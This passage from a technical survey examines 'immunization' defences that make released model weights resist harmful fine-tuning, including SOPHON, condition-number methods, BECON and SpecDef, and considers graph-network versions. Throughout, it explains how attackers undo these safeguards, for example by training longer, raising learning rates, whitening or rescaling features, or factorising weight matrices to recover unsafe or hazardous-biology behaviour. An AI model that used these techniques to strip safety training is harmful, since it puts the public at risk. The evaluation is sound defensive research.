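| CIFAR-10, new last layer, whole model fine-tuned | 85.1% | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, new last layer, only that layer trained | 44.5% | 56.2% | 10.4% |

A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 reached 62.7%. SOPHON therefore left the attacker far worse off than training from scratch, while the protected model lost 3.4 points on the original task. The last row is weaker evidence of the defence's effect, because training only the last layer was worse than training from scratch even on the unprotected model.

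The results were similar for four other restricted datasets, where the attacked models ended with accuracies between 8.8% and 19.6%. On one of these, the MNIST handwritten digits, a network trained from scratch reached 98.4% and the unprotected model 99.0%, so starting from the unprotected model gave hardly any advantage for SOPHON to remove.

SOPHON also worked on five architectures. The smallest, a VGG network with 9.6 million parameters, is about the size of the molecular networks CheMeleon and MiniMol. Its accuracy on the original task fell from 95.4% to 91.2%, and the attacker reached 18.0%. Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models can be better at both keeping their original accuracy and resisting fine-tuning. Their results support this only weakly, since original accuracy fell by 3.4 to 4.2 points across all five.

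*SOPHON* also protects a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. The model was pretrained on small photographs, and photographs of faces were the restricted domain. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning, its error on faces was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. Its error on the original images rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. *SOPHON* does not test larger image generators, and *Patronus* (2025), a defence for text-to-image models, argues that the complicated structure of these models makes the approach hard to apply.

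The protection weakened when the attacker changed optimiser and trained for longer. Most of the tests used gradient descent with momentum. With Adam and Adadelta, which adapt their step sizes, the attacked CAFormer reached 50.2% and 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs. Accuracy was still rising, so Deng and colleagues trained for 30 more epochs and reached 75.6% and 78.8%. Training from scratch with the same optimisers had given about 64% in 20 epochs. An attacker who trained for long enough therefore gained from the protected weights, although Deng and colleagues estimate that this took ten times as many epochs as training from scratch.

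The simulated attackers had also used Adam, so unfamiliarity with the optimiser cannot explain its success. The length of the attack probably matters more, since each simulated attacker took 50 steps and the real one took about 12,500. This is weak resistance, as Rosati and colleagues define it. Li and colleagues later tested other immunization methods and found that protection often fails when the real attack differs from the simulated one.

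Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) reported less favourable results in an independent test, *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*. They applied SOPHON to a VGG-13 network, using CIFAR and STL, two collections of photographs with the same classes, as the original and restricted domains. Accuracy in the original domain was 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training. An attacker with a tenth of the training data then raised accuracy in the restricted domain from 24.8% to 72.9%. Hong and colleagues tried only a few settings for each method and trained for at most 50 epochs, so more careful tuning might have helped. The overlap between the domains probably also contributed, because a network that must recognise ships in one collection but fail to learn them in the other has a harder task than one whose original and restricted classes mostly differ.

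Neither study measured trainability, which is the most important missing result for pretrained molecular encoders.

SOPHON's need for restricted data is another limitation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, argue that publishers cannot know in advance what others will do with a model. For language models, they instead train only 70% of the weights and publish all of them without revealing which ones were trained. Fine-tuning the whole model then changes the untrained weights too, which hurts performance. On a sentiment task, full fine-tuning of a model with 1.1 billion parameters reached 76.0% instead of 83.1%. This method needs no restricted data, but unless the publisher tells harmless users which weights were trained, it hinders them as much as attackers.

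### Analysis: what a graph version would need

*Meta-GNN* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2019) shows that simulated fine-tuning, which SOPHON uses as its inner loop, can run on a graph network. Its goal is to make graph networks adapt faster. It repeatedly chooses some classes, samples one or three labelled nodes from each, fine-tunes on those nodes, and measures the loss on other nodes of the same classes. It then updates the starting weights to lower that loss. A graph version of SOPHON could sample nodes in the same way but update the weights to raise the loss. L2P-GNN, a pretraining method described in *A Survey of Pretraining on Graphs* (2022), also simulates fine-tuning to help later adaptation.

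On Cora, with one label per class, Zhou and colleagues raised the accuracy of the linear GNN from 61.6% to 65.3%, so starting weights evidently matter when fine-tuning is short. However, they cannot protect a linear GNN for long. SOPHON tries to leave the model in a local optimum that is hard to escape, but the linear GNN's training problem is convex, so it has no poor local optima. The defence therefore needs a network with a trained encoder, and the simulated attackers should include some that keep the encoder fixed and train only a new head.

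The publisher must decide whether the simulated attacker will face new classes, new graphs or both. *Graph Meta Learning via Local Subgraphs* (Huang and Zitnik, 2020) distinguishes new classes on a familiar graph, familiar classes on new graphs, and new classes on new graphs. For a node classifier, a publisher might simulate an attacker who uses a known social network to predict a private attribute of its members. For a molecular encoder, the restricted domain could be a group of toxicity assays, with some held back to test whether the defence generalizes. The publisher would need labels for the property it wants to stop attackers from predicting.

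SOPHON's attackers had tens of thousands of images, whereas someone adapting a molecular network may have 50 labelled molecules. The simulation should therefore draw labelled sets of many sizes, from a few labels to several hundred, and many different sets of each size. Zhou and colleagues found that results depended heavily on which nodes they picked, and on Cora they averaged over 50 random selections. Some simulated attackers should choose the most damaging nodes, because random selection would underestimate a real attacker who does so. The nodes used to measure the damage should lie at different distances from the labelled ones, because a label's effect can spread over several edges.

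In a linear GNN, the smoothed features $F$ never change, so the defender computes them once and each simulated step takes little computation. A deeper network has to repeat message passing at each step. On ogbn-arxiv, which has 169,000 nodes, a network with three layers of 256 numbers per node produces about 0.5 GB of intermediate values per step. Computing an exact derivative through 50 steps would require storing or recomputing about 26 GB of these values. Deng and colleagues' shortcut needs only the current step's values.

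Training on small pieces of the graph saves more memory. Huang and Zitnik cut out the neighbourhood of each node they need and train on those pieces, which let them handle a dataset of 1,840 graphs. With two rounds of message passing, everything that affects a node's prediction lies within two edges of it, provided the defender keeps the original edge weights. Molecules are already small, so 50 steps on 50 molecules would take little memory even with the exact derivative.

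### Analysis: can wrong labels be a restricted domain?

SOPHON assumes that the publisher can distinguish the restricted domain from the original one by its inputs or its task. An attacker who mislabels nodes of the original graph uses the same inputs and classes. The uniform loss is then useless, because it would push the network towards equal probabilities on the same nodes that it learns to classify in ordinary training.

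Inverse cross-entropy works better at first. If there are two classes and the attacker gives a node the wrong label, lowering $-\log(1-\hat y_{\text{wrong}})$ is the same as lowering $-\log\hat y_{\text{right}}$, which is ordinary cross-entropy on the true label. The two parts of the objective then no longer conflict before fine-tuning, and together they push the network to stay correct after training on wrong labels.

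True and false labels both spread through the inner product $f_v\cdot f_i$. An encoder that makes this product small stops a false label on node $i$ from affecting node $v$, but it also stops a true label from helping, and a user with so few labels depends on that help.

When fine-tuning starts with a new random head, no encoder can let an honest user learn two classes and also prevent an attacker from learning them with their names swapped. Suppose an honest user attaches a random head to the encoder and reaches 80% accuracy on classes A and B. An attacker who swaps the two names throughout the training data will, on average, also reach 80% on the swapped labels, because a random head treats both names alike.

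A narrower goal may be feasible. The publisher could list predictions that should never change, such as "toxic" for a set of known poisons, then simulate attackers who mislabel some of these compounds and check the model's predictions for the others. The objective would also need a term for simulated honest users, so that ordinary adaptation still works. Those users' data should include some mistakes, since *A Survey of Pretraining on Graphs* notes that laboratory labels for molecules are often inaccurate. Even then, an attacker could attach an MLP that overrides the output, as in the editing experiments, and no change to the released encoder would prevent that.

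## Immunization by shaping the loss surface

SOPHON finds resistant weights by simulating attacks. Another approach is to shape the harmful loss around the released weights, because its slope and curvature determine how quickly gradient descent can reduce it. Researchers have tested this on linear models, image classifiers and language models. However, a calculation for the linear GNN shows that the curvature does not depend on the labels, so an encoder that slows training on wrong labels slows training on correct labels for the same nodes just as much.

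### Condition numbers and gradient descent

Gradient descent is slow when the loss curves sharply in one direction and gently in another. The learning rate must be small enough to avoid overshooting in the sharp direction, so each step makes little progress in the gentle one. For a convex loss, the largest and smallest singular values of the Hessian, $\sigma_{\max}$ and $\sigma_{\min}$, measure the sharpest and gentlest curvature. Their ratio $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is the condition number.

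Suppose the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. With a suitable constant learning rate, gradient descent then satisfies

$$\lVert w_t-w^*\rVert^2\le\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^t\lVert w_0-w^*\rVert^2$$

where $w_t$ is the head after $t$ steps and $w^*$ is the best head. If $\kappa=2$, the bound halves at every step. If $\kappa=100$, it has only fallen to 37% of its starting value after 100 steps.

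### An immunized encoder

In *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, Zheng, Bai and colleagues use this bound to define immunization against linear probing. Their encoder is a square matrix $\theta$ that turns an input $x$ into $x\theta$, and the attacker trains a linear head on top of it with a squared loss. If the rows of $X_H$ are the inputs of the harmful task, the Hessian for the head is

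$$H_H=\theta^\top X_H^\top X_H\,\theta$$

up to a constant factor that cancels in $\kappa$. The Hessian $H_P$ for the original task has the same form, with that task's inputs $X_P$. An immunized encoder makes $\kappa(H_H)$ much larger than it would be on the raw inputs, keeps $\kappa(H_P)$ no larger than on the raw inputs, and leaves performance on the original task about the same. Any invertible $\theta$ meets the last condition exactly, because the head can undo it.

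To find such an encoder, they add two penalties to the ordinary training loss. For a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$, smaller dimension $p$ and rank $k$, the penalties are

$$R_{\text{well}}=\frac12\sigma_{\max}^2-\frac1{2p}\sum_i\sigma_i^2,\qquad R_{\text{ill}}=\frac{1}{\frac1{2k}\sum_i\sigma_i^2-\frac12\sigma_{\min}^2}$$

$R_{\text{well}}$, which comes from earlier work, is zero when all the singular values are equal. $R_{\text{ill}}$ is small when the smallest singular value is far below the rest. Training minimises $R_{\text{well}}(H_P)$, $R_{\text{ill}}(H_H)$ and the loss on the original task together. Each step updates the head for the original task, then updates the encoder with each penalty's gradient multiplied by the inverse of the matching $X^\top X$.

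Zheng and colleagues prove that, with this multiplication, a small enough step on either penalty alone moves $\kappa$ in the intended direction, provided the relevant extreme singular value is unique. The proof does not cover the three terms combined, so the balance between them needs tuning. The algorithm uses the harmful task's inputs but not its labels.

### Results on linear and image models

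One test used a house-sales dataset with 79 features. The original task was to predict lot area, and the harmful task was to predict sale price for houses in a different type of zone. The table shows each condition number as a multiple of its value on the raw inputs. IMMA is an earlier method that, like SOPHON, simulates fine-tuning.

| Method | Harmful task | Original task | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
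| $R_{\text{ill}}$ only | 90.0 | 72.4 | 1.2 |
| IMMA | 7.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Optimising $\kappa$ directly | 1.5 | 0.016 | 92.6 |
| Full method | 18.9 | 0.053 | 356.2 |

Raising only the harmful task's condition number made the original task almost as hard. The full method avoided this, but its ratio of 356 overstates the obstacle to an attacker because it combines a 19-fold increase in the harmful task's condition number with a 19-fold decrease in the original task's. Only the increase hinders an attack. On 90 pairs of tasks built from the MNIST digits, the harmful task's condition number grew 6.3-fold on average.

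Zheng and colleagues also immunized two image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the last two convolutional blocks of a ResNet-18 and the last block of a vision transformer (ViT). The harmful tasks were recognising car models (Cars) and guessing the country where a photograph was taken (Country211). Here the multiples are relative to the unprotected network.

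| Network and harmful task | Harmful $\kappa$ | Original $\kappa$ | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Cars | 2.4 | 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet-18, Country211 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| ViT, Cars | 7.9 | 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| ViT, Country211 | 20.9 | 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

Linear probing on Cars progressed more slowly on the immunized networks than on those from the other methods. But even if training time grew in proportion to $\kappa$, the attacker would need only 2 to 21 times as many steps, and linear probing takes little compute. The estimates of $\kappa$ are also rough, because they come from groups of 100 images. The ResNet represents each image by 512 numbers, but a group can be used to measure curvature in at most 100 directions.

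In all these experiments, the harmful task had different inputs from the original task, so none of them tested an attacker who puts wrong labels on the original inputs.

### Why a large condition number is not enough

A large $\kappa$ lowers the minimum speed that the convergence bound guarantees, but training can still be much faster. For example, if $\kappa=100$ and the attacker's labels require a change only along the direction of sharpest curvature, one step with learning rate $1/\sigma_{\max}$ reaches the optimum of a quadratic loss.

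In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues make this objection and derive a lower bound on the loss that remains. For $\kappa>2$ and a learning rate $\eta$ from $1/(\kappa\sigma_{\max})$ up to $2/\sigma_{\max}$,

$$L(w_{t+1})-L^*\ \ge\ \Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t+1)}\big(L(w_0)-L^*\big)-\Big(\eta-\frac1{\kappa\sigma_{\max}}\Big)\Big(1-\frac1{\kappa^2}\Big)\sum_{i\le t}\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)^{3(t-i)}\lVert\nabla L(w_i)\rVert^2$$

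where $L^*$ is the lowest possible harmful loss. The first term stays large when $\kappa$ is large, and the second subtracts the squared gradients at every step so far. When $\kappa$ is very large, the inequality comes down to a simple fact about convex losses: one step reduces the loss by at most $\eta\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2$. The bound therefore guarantees slow training only if the harmful gradients are small as well.

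The publisher chooses only the starting point of the attacker's path, while the sum covers the gradients along the whole path. The result also assumes a strongly convex loss and full-batch gradient descent, and neither assumption holds when someone fine-tunes a language model.

### BECON

Nguyen and colleagues turned this analysis into BECON, a method for language models that flattens the harmful loss and also increases its condition number. The training objective is

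$$L_{\text{align}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{plateau}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{min}}-\lambda_3L_{\text{max}}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on harmful requests paired with safe answers. The plateau loss measures how much an attacker would gain from one step:

1. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss and move the weights a fixed distance $\rho$ in the direction that reduces it.
2. Measure how far the loss falls on each harmful example.
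3. Average these decreases, giving more weight to the examples whose loss changed most.

For a small $\rho$, the harmful loss decreases by about $\rho\lVert\nabla L_H\rVert$, so minimising this decrease favours weights where the harmful gradient is small. This takes far less computation than SOPHON's 50 simulated steps.

The last two terms change the curvature. The Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so BECON splits each harmful batch into groups of four examples and uses the squared length of each group's gradient as a rough measure of curvature. Training reduces the smallest of these values, $L_{\text{min}}$, and increases the largest, $L_{\text{max}}$. Nguyen and colleagues checked the effect on one small set of weights in a model with 0.6 billion parameters, where $\sigma_{\min}$ fell and $\sigma_{\max}$ rose as intended. Increasing $L_{\text{max}}$ partly conflicts with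 the plateau loss, which penalises long harmful gradients.

A small harmful gradient could also mean that the model has already learned the harmful behaviour. The safe answers in the first term guard against this. Before any attack, the immunized Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 0.67% of malicious prompts, compared with 0.81% for a model with ordinary safety training.

### Results on language models

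In the first setting, a provider fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on 1,000 examples from a customer, 200 of which are harmful. The harmless examples come from one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, or solving school mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of malicious prompts that the fine-tuned model answers harmfully, as classified by a moderation model.

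| Preparation before fine-tuning | Reviews | News | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 36.3 | 34.6 | 23.9 |
| Method of Zheng and colleagues, adapted | 38.6 | 38.0 | 27.8 |
| BECON, curvature terms only | 12.5 | 13.6 | 20.1 |
| BECON, plateau loss only | 13.1 | 15.9 | 8.9 |
| BECON, complete | 11.2 | 13.6 | 3.7 |

(Another run of the plateau loss alone gave 10.4 on mathematics.) Zheng and colleagues' method did no better than ordinary safety training. One likely reason is that it controls the curvature for a linear head, whereas this fine-tuning adjusted weights throughout the model.

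The evidence that BECON needs both parts is mixed. On mathematics the combination clearly helped, but on reviews and news either part alone gave most of the protection. On a newer model, Qwen3-4B, the curvature terms alone did better on mathematics than the full method, with 3.1% harmful answers compared with 4.8%.

The second setting is closer to a public release, because the attacker has the weights and fine-tunes on harmful examples only. Booster, an earlier defence, uses a term very similar to the plateau loss but does nothing about the condition number. These are the percentages of harmful answers after different numbers of epochs:

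| Epochs | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | 1.4 | 2.6 | 24.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |
| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 52.5 |

BECON delayed the attack, but about half of the answers were harmful after 50 epochs. Adding the curvature terms gave no clear advantage over Booster. An attacker could also speed up the attack by raising the learning rate. Over five epochs, an increase from $10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ raised the share of harmful answers with BECON from 1.0% to 34.3%. Most of these figures come from one random seed, although two more runs at 20 epochs gave similar values for BECON.

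The attacks above trained low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the model's layers. Nguyen and colleagues also tried updating every weight with 100 harmful examples, and harmful answers stayed below 6%. They did not report how the same attack affects an unprotected model, so the rate may have stayed low because the attack was weak.

BECON reduced accuracy on easy science questions from 76.3% to 71.7% and on common-sense sentence completion from 59.0% to 55.3%. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, rose by 3.6 points. After fine-tuning, the immunized model was slightly better than the original at sorting news (88.5% against 84.1%) but worse at mathematics (16.0% against 18.2%).

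The method did better at keeping knowledge out of a model. Nguyen and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous biology and then fine-tuned it on the forgotten material for three epochs. Accuracy on a biosecurity test rose from 26% to 51% without BECON and stayed at 26% with it. When they used 60 relearning examples, accuracy reached 63% without BECON and 36% with it.

### Analysis: the curvature contains no labels

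For the linear GNN, let the rows of $F$ be the smoothed features of the labelled nodes. The publisher adds an encoder $\theta$, so the head receives $F\theta$. With a squared loss, the Hessian for the head is

$$\theta^\top F^\top F\,\theta$$

and the labels do not appear in it. If an attacker and an honest user label the same 50 nodes, they face the same condition number and the same convergence bound, however many of the attacker's labels are wrong. The algorithm of Zheng and colleagues could not tell the two apart, because it never receives harmful labels.

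Their two penalties then conflict. If the original and harmful tasks use the same nodes and each node has two features, $R_{\text{well}}=(\sigma_{\max}^2-\sigma_{\min}^2)/4$ and $R_{\text{ill}}$ is its reciprocal, so any change to the encoder that reduces one increases the other.

The problem remains with cross-entropy. For two classes, its Hessian weights each node by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for one class. This weight depends on the prediction, not the label, so the two users' Hessians are identical at the start and differ later only because their heads have learned different parameters.

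In a deeper GNN, the full Hessian has an extra part that does depend on the labels. BECON's theory omits this part, which is often small, and estimates the rest using labels sampled from the model's own predictions. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues used the real harmful labels because this was simpler. Switching to sampled labels changed the rate of harmful answers by at most 1.7 points, so using the real labels evidently did little to improve the curvature terms.

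Labels can still affect the actual speed of training. *Optimization of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) proves that gradient descent on linear GNNs reaches the best solution, and finds that it does so faster when the labels are well distributed. Some labels mainly require changes in high-curvature directions, where learning is fast. A defender cannot rely on this, because wrong labels are not necessarily slower to learn. For example, an attacker who swaps the two class names trains the model exactly as fast as an honest user if both start with an output head of zeros.

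### Analysis: undoing the encoder by rescaling

The six-node graph from earlier shows how little a large condition number may achieve. With the raw features of all six nodes, $\kappa=1$. After smoothing,

$$F^\top F=\begin{pmatrix}2.625&0.375\\0.375&2.625\end{pmatrix}$$

which has singular values 3 and 2.25, so $\kappa=4/3$. Suppose the publisher adds the encoder $\theta=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.1)$, which divides the second feature by 10. This raises $\kappa$ to about 102. To bring the squared distance from the best head down to 1% of its starting value, the convergence bound now allows about 470 steps instead of four. The publisher also changes the head from $(2,-2)$ to $(2,-20)$, so all the predictions stay the same.

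The earlier attack, which mislabels only node 1, still works in the same number of steps because the encoder leaves that node's features unchanged. The condition number of 102 describes training on all six nodes, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who trains on only one.

The encoder does slow an attack on node 5, whose features it shrinks from (0, 1) to (0, 0.1). With a learning rate of 1, labelling node 5 as class A flips its prediction after about 286 steps instead of three. But if class A were the correct label, an honest user would need just as many steps to fix the mistake.

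An attacker can avoid even this delay by multiplying the second coordinate by 10 and dividing the second head weight by 10. The predictions do not change, $\kappa$ returns to 4/3, and the attack on node 5 takes three steps again. Many people rescale features to a similar range before fitting a linear classifier, so they might remove this defence without knowing it was there.

A publisher could hide the imbalance by rotating the features so that no single coordinate looks small. The attacker would then compute $\theta^\top F^\top F\theta$ and use it to give all directions equal spread, a standard procedure called whitening. Whitening needs inputs but no labels, and it is quick because a typical encoder outputs only a few hundred numbers. It also works on the output of a deep encoder, so the attacker keeps the useful features learned in pretraining. It fails only if the encoder has destroyed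 information or made it too faint to distinguish from rounding error, and honest users would lose that information too.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that, under full fine-tuning of deep networks, an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by enlarging the model.

### Analysis: do small gradients help?

Unlike the Hessian, the gradient contains the labels, but in the linear GNN a plateau blocks training on correct labels and allows training on wrong ones. Each labelled node's gradient is the model's error on the label times the node's features, and a confident, correct model has a far larger error on a wrong label than on a correct one.

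The publisher cannot make this error small without making the model wrong, so the only option is to shrink the features. Suppose the encoder multiplies every feature by 0.01 and the publisher multiplies the head by 100 to keep the predictions the same. Node 1 has a score of 2, so before the scaling, a wrong label on it gave a gradient of length 0.88. After the scaling, the gradient has length 0.0088, and one step changes the score by 0.000088 instead of 0.88, because smaller features reduce both the gradient and the effect of each weight change on the score.

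A learning rate 10,000 times larger restores the original speed exactly and is just as stable, because the curvature has fallen by the same factor. For this reason, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues doubt that flattening the loss can work. With Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, a learning rate 100 times larger is enough.

BECON tries to prevent this by increasing the curvature of the loss in some directions, so that training becomes unstable at very large learning rates. In the linear GNN, this again means making some features much larger than others, and whitening removes the difference.

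### Analysis: where immunization could still work

Curvature can distinguish a harmful task from a legitimate one if their inputs differ, as they did in the experiments of Zheng and colleagues. A simple bound shows how much they must differ. For each direction in feature space, divide the spread of the harmful inputs (measured by $X_H^\top X_H$) by the spread of the original inputs. Let $r$ be the largest of these quotients divided by the smallest. Then every invertible encoder satisfies

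$$\kappa(H_H)\le r\,\kappa(H_P)$$

because $\theta$ stretches both datasets in the same way. If both tasks use the same nodes, $r=1$ and the encoder cannot make one harder than the other. A publisher can calculate $r$ before training, using inputs without labels.

Suppose the original inputs have spreads of 100 and 1 along two features, and the harmful inputs have spreads of 2 and 1. Dividing the harmful spreads by the original ones gives 0.02 and 1, so $r=50$. The encoder $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\,1)$ reduces $\kappa$ for the original task from 100 to 1 and raises it for the harmful task from 2 to 50. Zheng and colleagues suggest that immunization is impossible when the two datasets have the same main directions in the same order. This example has that property but still meets their definition of immunization, so $r$ is a better guide to whether immunization is possible.

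For a linear GNN, the inputs in this bound are the smoothed features, so a different graph can change $r$ even when the raw features stay the same. In the six-node example, suppose the harmful task uses a second graph where every class A node links to every class B node and to nothing else. Smoothing on this graph gives $\kappa=4$, and comparing the two graphs gives $r=3$. If the publisher keeps $\kappa$ at or below 4/3 on the original graph, the encoder cannot raise $\kappa$ on the second graph above its starting value of 4, so it cannot immunize the model against the harmful task even though the graphs are very different.

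Immunization is more promising when the features themselves differ. For example, a publisher might want to support solubility prediction for drug-like molecules and obstruct training on an unrelated family of toxins. If the two groups vary along different features, $r$ could be large. By contrast, two large random samples of papers from a single citation network would have nearly the same spread in every direction, so $r$ would be close to 1.

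Even a large $r$ does not stop an attacker from whitening the features. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues distinguish accidental misuse from attacks by motivated people, and this kind of immunization is better suited to accidental misuse. It could slow someone who runs a standard fine-tuning script on the wrong molecules, provided the script does not rescale the encoder's output.

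## Testing immunized models against attacks they were not trained on

An immunization method usually looks strongest against the attack its designers simulated. In 2026, several groups tested immunized image and language models against other attacks, and most of the protection disappeared. Nobody appears to have run such tests on an immunized GNN, although similar tests showed that older graph defences were weaker than they had first appeared.

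### Changing one part of the attack

Li and colleagues tested four published methods by changing the attacker's data, training settings or starting weights, usually one at a time. Two of the methods, IMMA and the condition-number method of Zheng and colleagues (here called CONDNUM), were described earlier. MIMA protects against several harmful targets at once, and CLAMP is designed to stop harmful fine-tuning from making progress even over thousands of steps. The tests used IMMA, MIMA and CLAMP to protect Stable Diffusion, an image generator, against fine-tuning to imitate particular artists, and CONDNUM and CLAMP to protect a ResNet-18 classifier against fine-tuning on four tasks, such as recognising car models.

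Their measure of protection is the similarity gap ratio (SGR):

$$\text{SGR}=100\times\frac{U_{\text{open}}-U_{\text{imm}}}{U_{\text{open}}}$$

Here $U$ is performance on the harmful task after the attack, for the unprotected model ($U_{\text{open}}$) and the immunized one ($U_{\text{imm}}$). For Stable Diffusion, it measures how closely the generated images resemble the artist's style. An SGR of zero means no protection, and a negative value means that immunization made the attack easier. These are averages over five artists:

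| Attack on Stable Diffusion | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original evaluations | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Training images from a different generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Captions that describe the style without naming the artist | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| Tiny image changes computed from the released weights | 12.6 | 23.5 |
| All three data changes together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 3.5 | 9.2 |
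| Attention weights rescaled, outputs unchanged | 8.1 | 9.6 |

Raising the learning rate, the change that takes the least effort, did the most damage. It also cut MIMA's average SGR from 20.8 to −5.3. For IMMA and CLAMP, the unprotected model's results changed by at most 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1, so SGR fell because the immunized model learned the styles better.

The last row of the table shows that part of the protection in Stable Diffusion depended on how the weights were scaled. This supports the earlier argument about the linear GNN, where rescaling the features removed the defence without changing any prediction.

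Li and colleagues also found one reason the captions matter. The immunizing weight changes amplified the network's response to the protected artist's name 58 to 111 times, but its response to other artists' names only 11 to 15 times, so much of the protection depended on the name. A GNN publisher who simulates attacks on a single toxicity assay could similarly tie the protection to some incidental feature of the compounds in that assay.

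On the classifier, replacing plain gradient descent with Adam reduced CONDNUM's SGR from 21.0 to 4.5 for car models and from 35.6 to 10.1 on a larger vehicle dataset. This is unsurprising because the convergence bound behind the method covers gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. For dishes and flowers, SGR was below 6 even in the original setting.

The defender's data also matter. When Li and colleagues immunized the classifier with synthetic instead of real images of the harmful classes, SGR for car models fell from 21.0 to 6.7. A publisher who lacks real data for a restricted property and generates substitutes should expect a similar loss.

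The immunized models kept some protection against attacks they were not trained on. CLAMP's SGR for the illustrator Kelly McKernan fell from 37.2 to 31.9 after all three data changes, and to 23.8 at the higher learning rate. CONDNUM's fell from 35.6 to 26.6 on the larger vehicle dataset when the attacker altered the training images. However, Li and colleagues never combined the data changes with a higher learning rate, so an attacker who did both might do better. They also tested only low-rank adapters and linear probes, not full fine-tuning.

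Preparing for a known change did not help much either. Immunizing with IMMA on five captions instead of one left SGR at 8.8 against captions that omit the artist's name. This was a mild form of preparation, since all five captions still named the artist. A more direct test used the attacker's learning rate, three times the usual one, during immunization. SGR was then 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, compared with 6.8 and 20.6 without this preparation.

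CLAMP's results on three small language models show how a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. After ordinary harmful fine-tuning, the immunized models answered 0.6% to 4.8% of harmful requests. One of them had an SGR of about 80, which together with its answer rate implies that the unprotected model answered only about 6%, so the attack barely worked even without immunization. When Li and colleagues added text optimised against the immunized model to the training requests, the rates rose to between 60% and 82%, and the advantage over the unprotected models largely disappeared.

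### Training for longer

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, change only the length of the attack. They survey fifteen defences for language models and argue that all of them make narrow assumptions about the attacker. Some keep the model safe under small changes to its weights or activations. Others remove harmful information from its representations, simulate a short attack, or make harmful training damage the model's general ability. After release, nothing keeps the weights near the region where these properties were trained, so enough further training moves the model out of it. SOPHON, which simulates 50 steps, also fits this description.

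They then applied six of the defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The smallest increase was only 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the average was 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose within the first 1,125 steps, over about the same period as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended one.

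One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. But even before the attack, Zephyr with VAA answered only 42.5% of general questions correctly, compared with 66.4% without a defence. On Qwen3, harmfulness under VAA peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241 while accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%, which suggests the attack was ruining the model. Each run used one random seed, so small differences between the defences mean little. The scores are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it, because they do not measure how far the weights had moved when the protection failed.

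The number of retraining steps needed to break a defence depends heavily on the learning rate. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues retrained language models on hazardous biology that ten earlier defences had removed or suppressed, and counted the steps until accuracy on a biosecurity test passed 60%. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a model protected by TAR, which trains against simulated attacks, was still at 31% after 510 steps. At $3\times10^{-5}$, it passed 60% after 66 steps. All ten defences failed at that higher rate, after an average of 126 steps, compared with 10 for an undefended model.

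Which defence looks better can depend on when the tester stops the attack. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares BECON with RepNoise, which pushes representations of harmful text towards random noise. After five epochs, 1% of answers were harmful with BECON and 13% with RepNoise, but after 20 epochs BECON was worse, with 27% against 16%.

### The limit on slowing fine-tuning

Most of these defences delay an attack, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues built one called SpecDef to test whether the delay could be made long enough. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor $\alpha$ and adds layers that cancel the change, so the model's outputs stay the same. The loss becomes so sharply curved that any learning rate large enough to be useful makes training unstable.

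With SpecDef at $\alpha=10{,}000$, training on the hazardous biology data failed at every learning rate tested. Three optimisers that adapt to curvature also failed once $\alpha$ was large enough. However, SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning just as thoroughly, so it fails the trainability condition. An attacker who recognises the inserted layers can also merge them back into their neighbours.

A publisher might hide the change better, but their theorem still gives the attacker a way out. Suppose the largest singular value in any of $n$ weight matrices is $M$. An attacker can split each matrix into a product of $k$ matrices, which requires at most $(k-1)n$ extra linear layers, and reduce the largest singular value to

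$$M^{1/k}$$

For example, if $M$ is a million and $k=3$, it falls to 100. The defender can freely raise $M$ a thousandfold, but the attacker can counter this by adding a few more layers. On a language model with 360 million parameters, undoing SpecDef took about 4 times as many parameters for $\alpha=10^5$ and 10 times as many for $\alpha=10^7$. With $\alpha=10^7$, a training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7.

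The construction also applies to graph convolutional layers. Such a layer computes $SHW$ before its nonlinearity, and replacing $W$ with an equal product $W_1W_2$ leaves the result unchanged and needs no extra message passing. A CheMeleon ten times larger would have 87 million parameters, still far fewer than that small language model.

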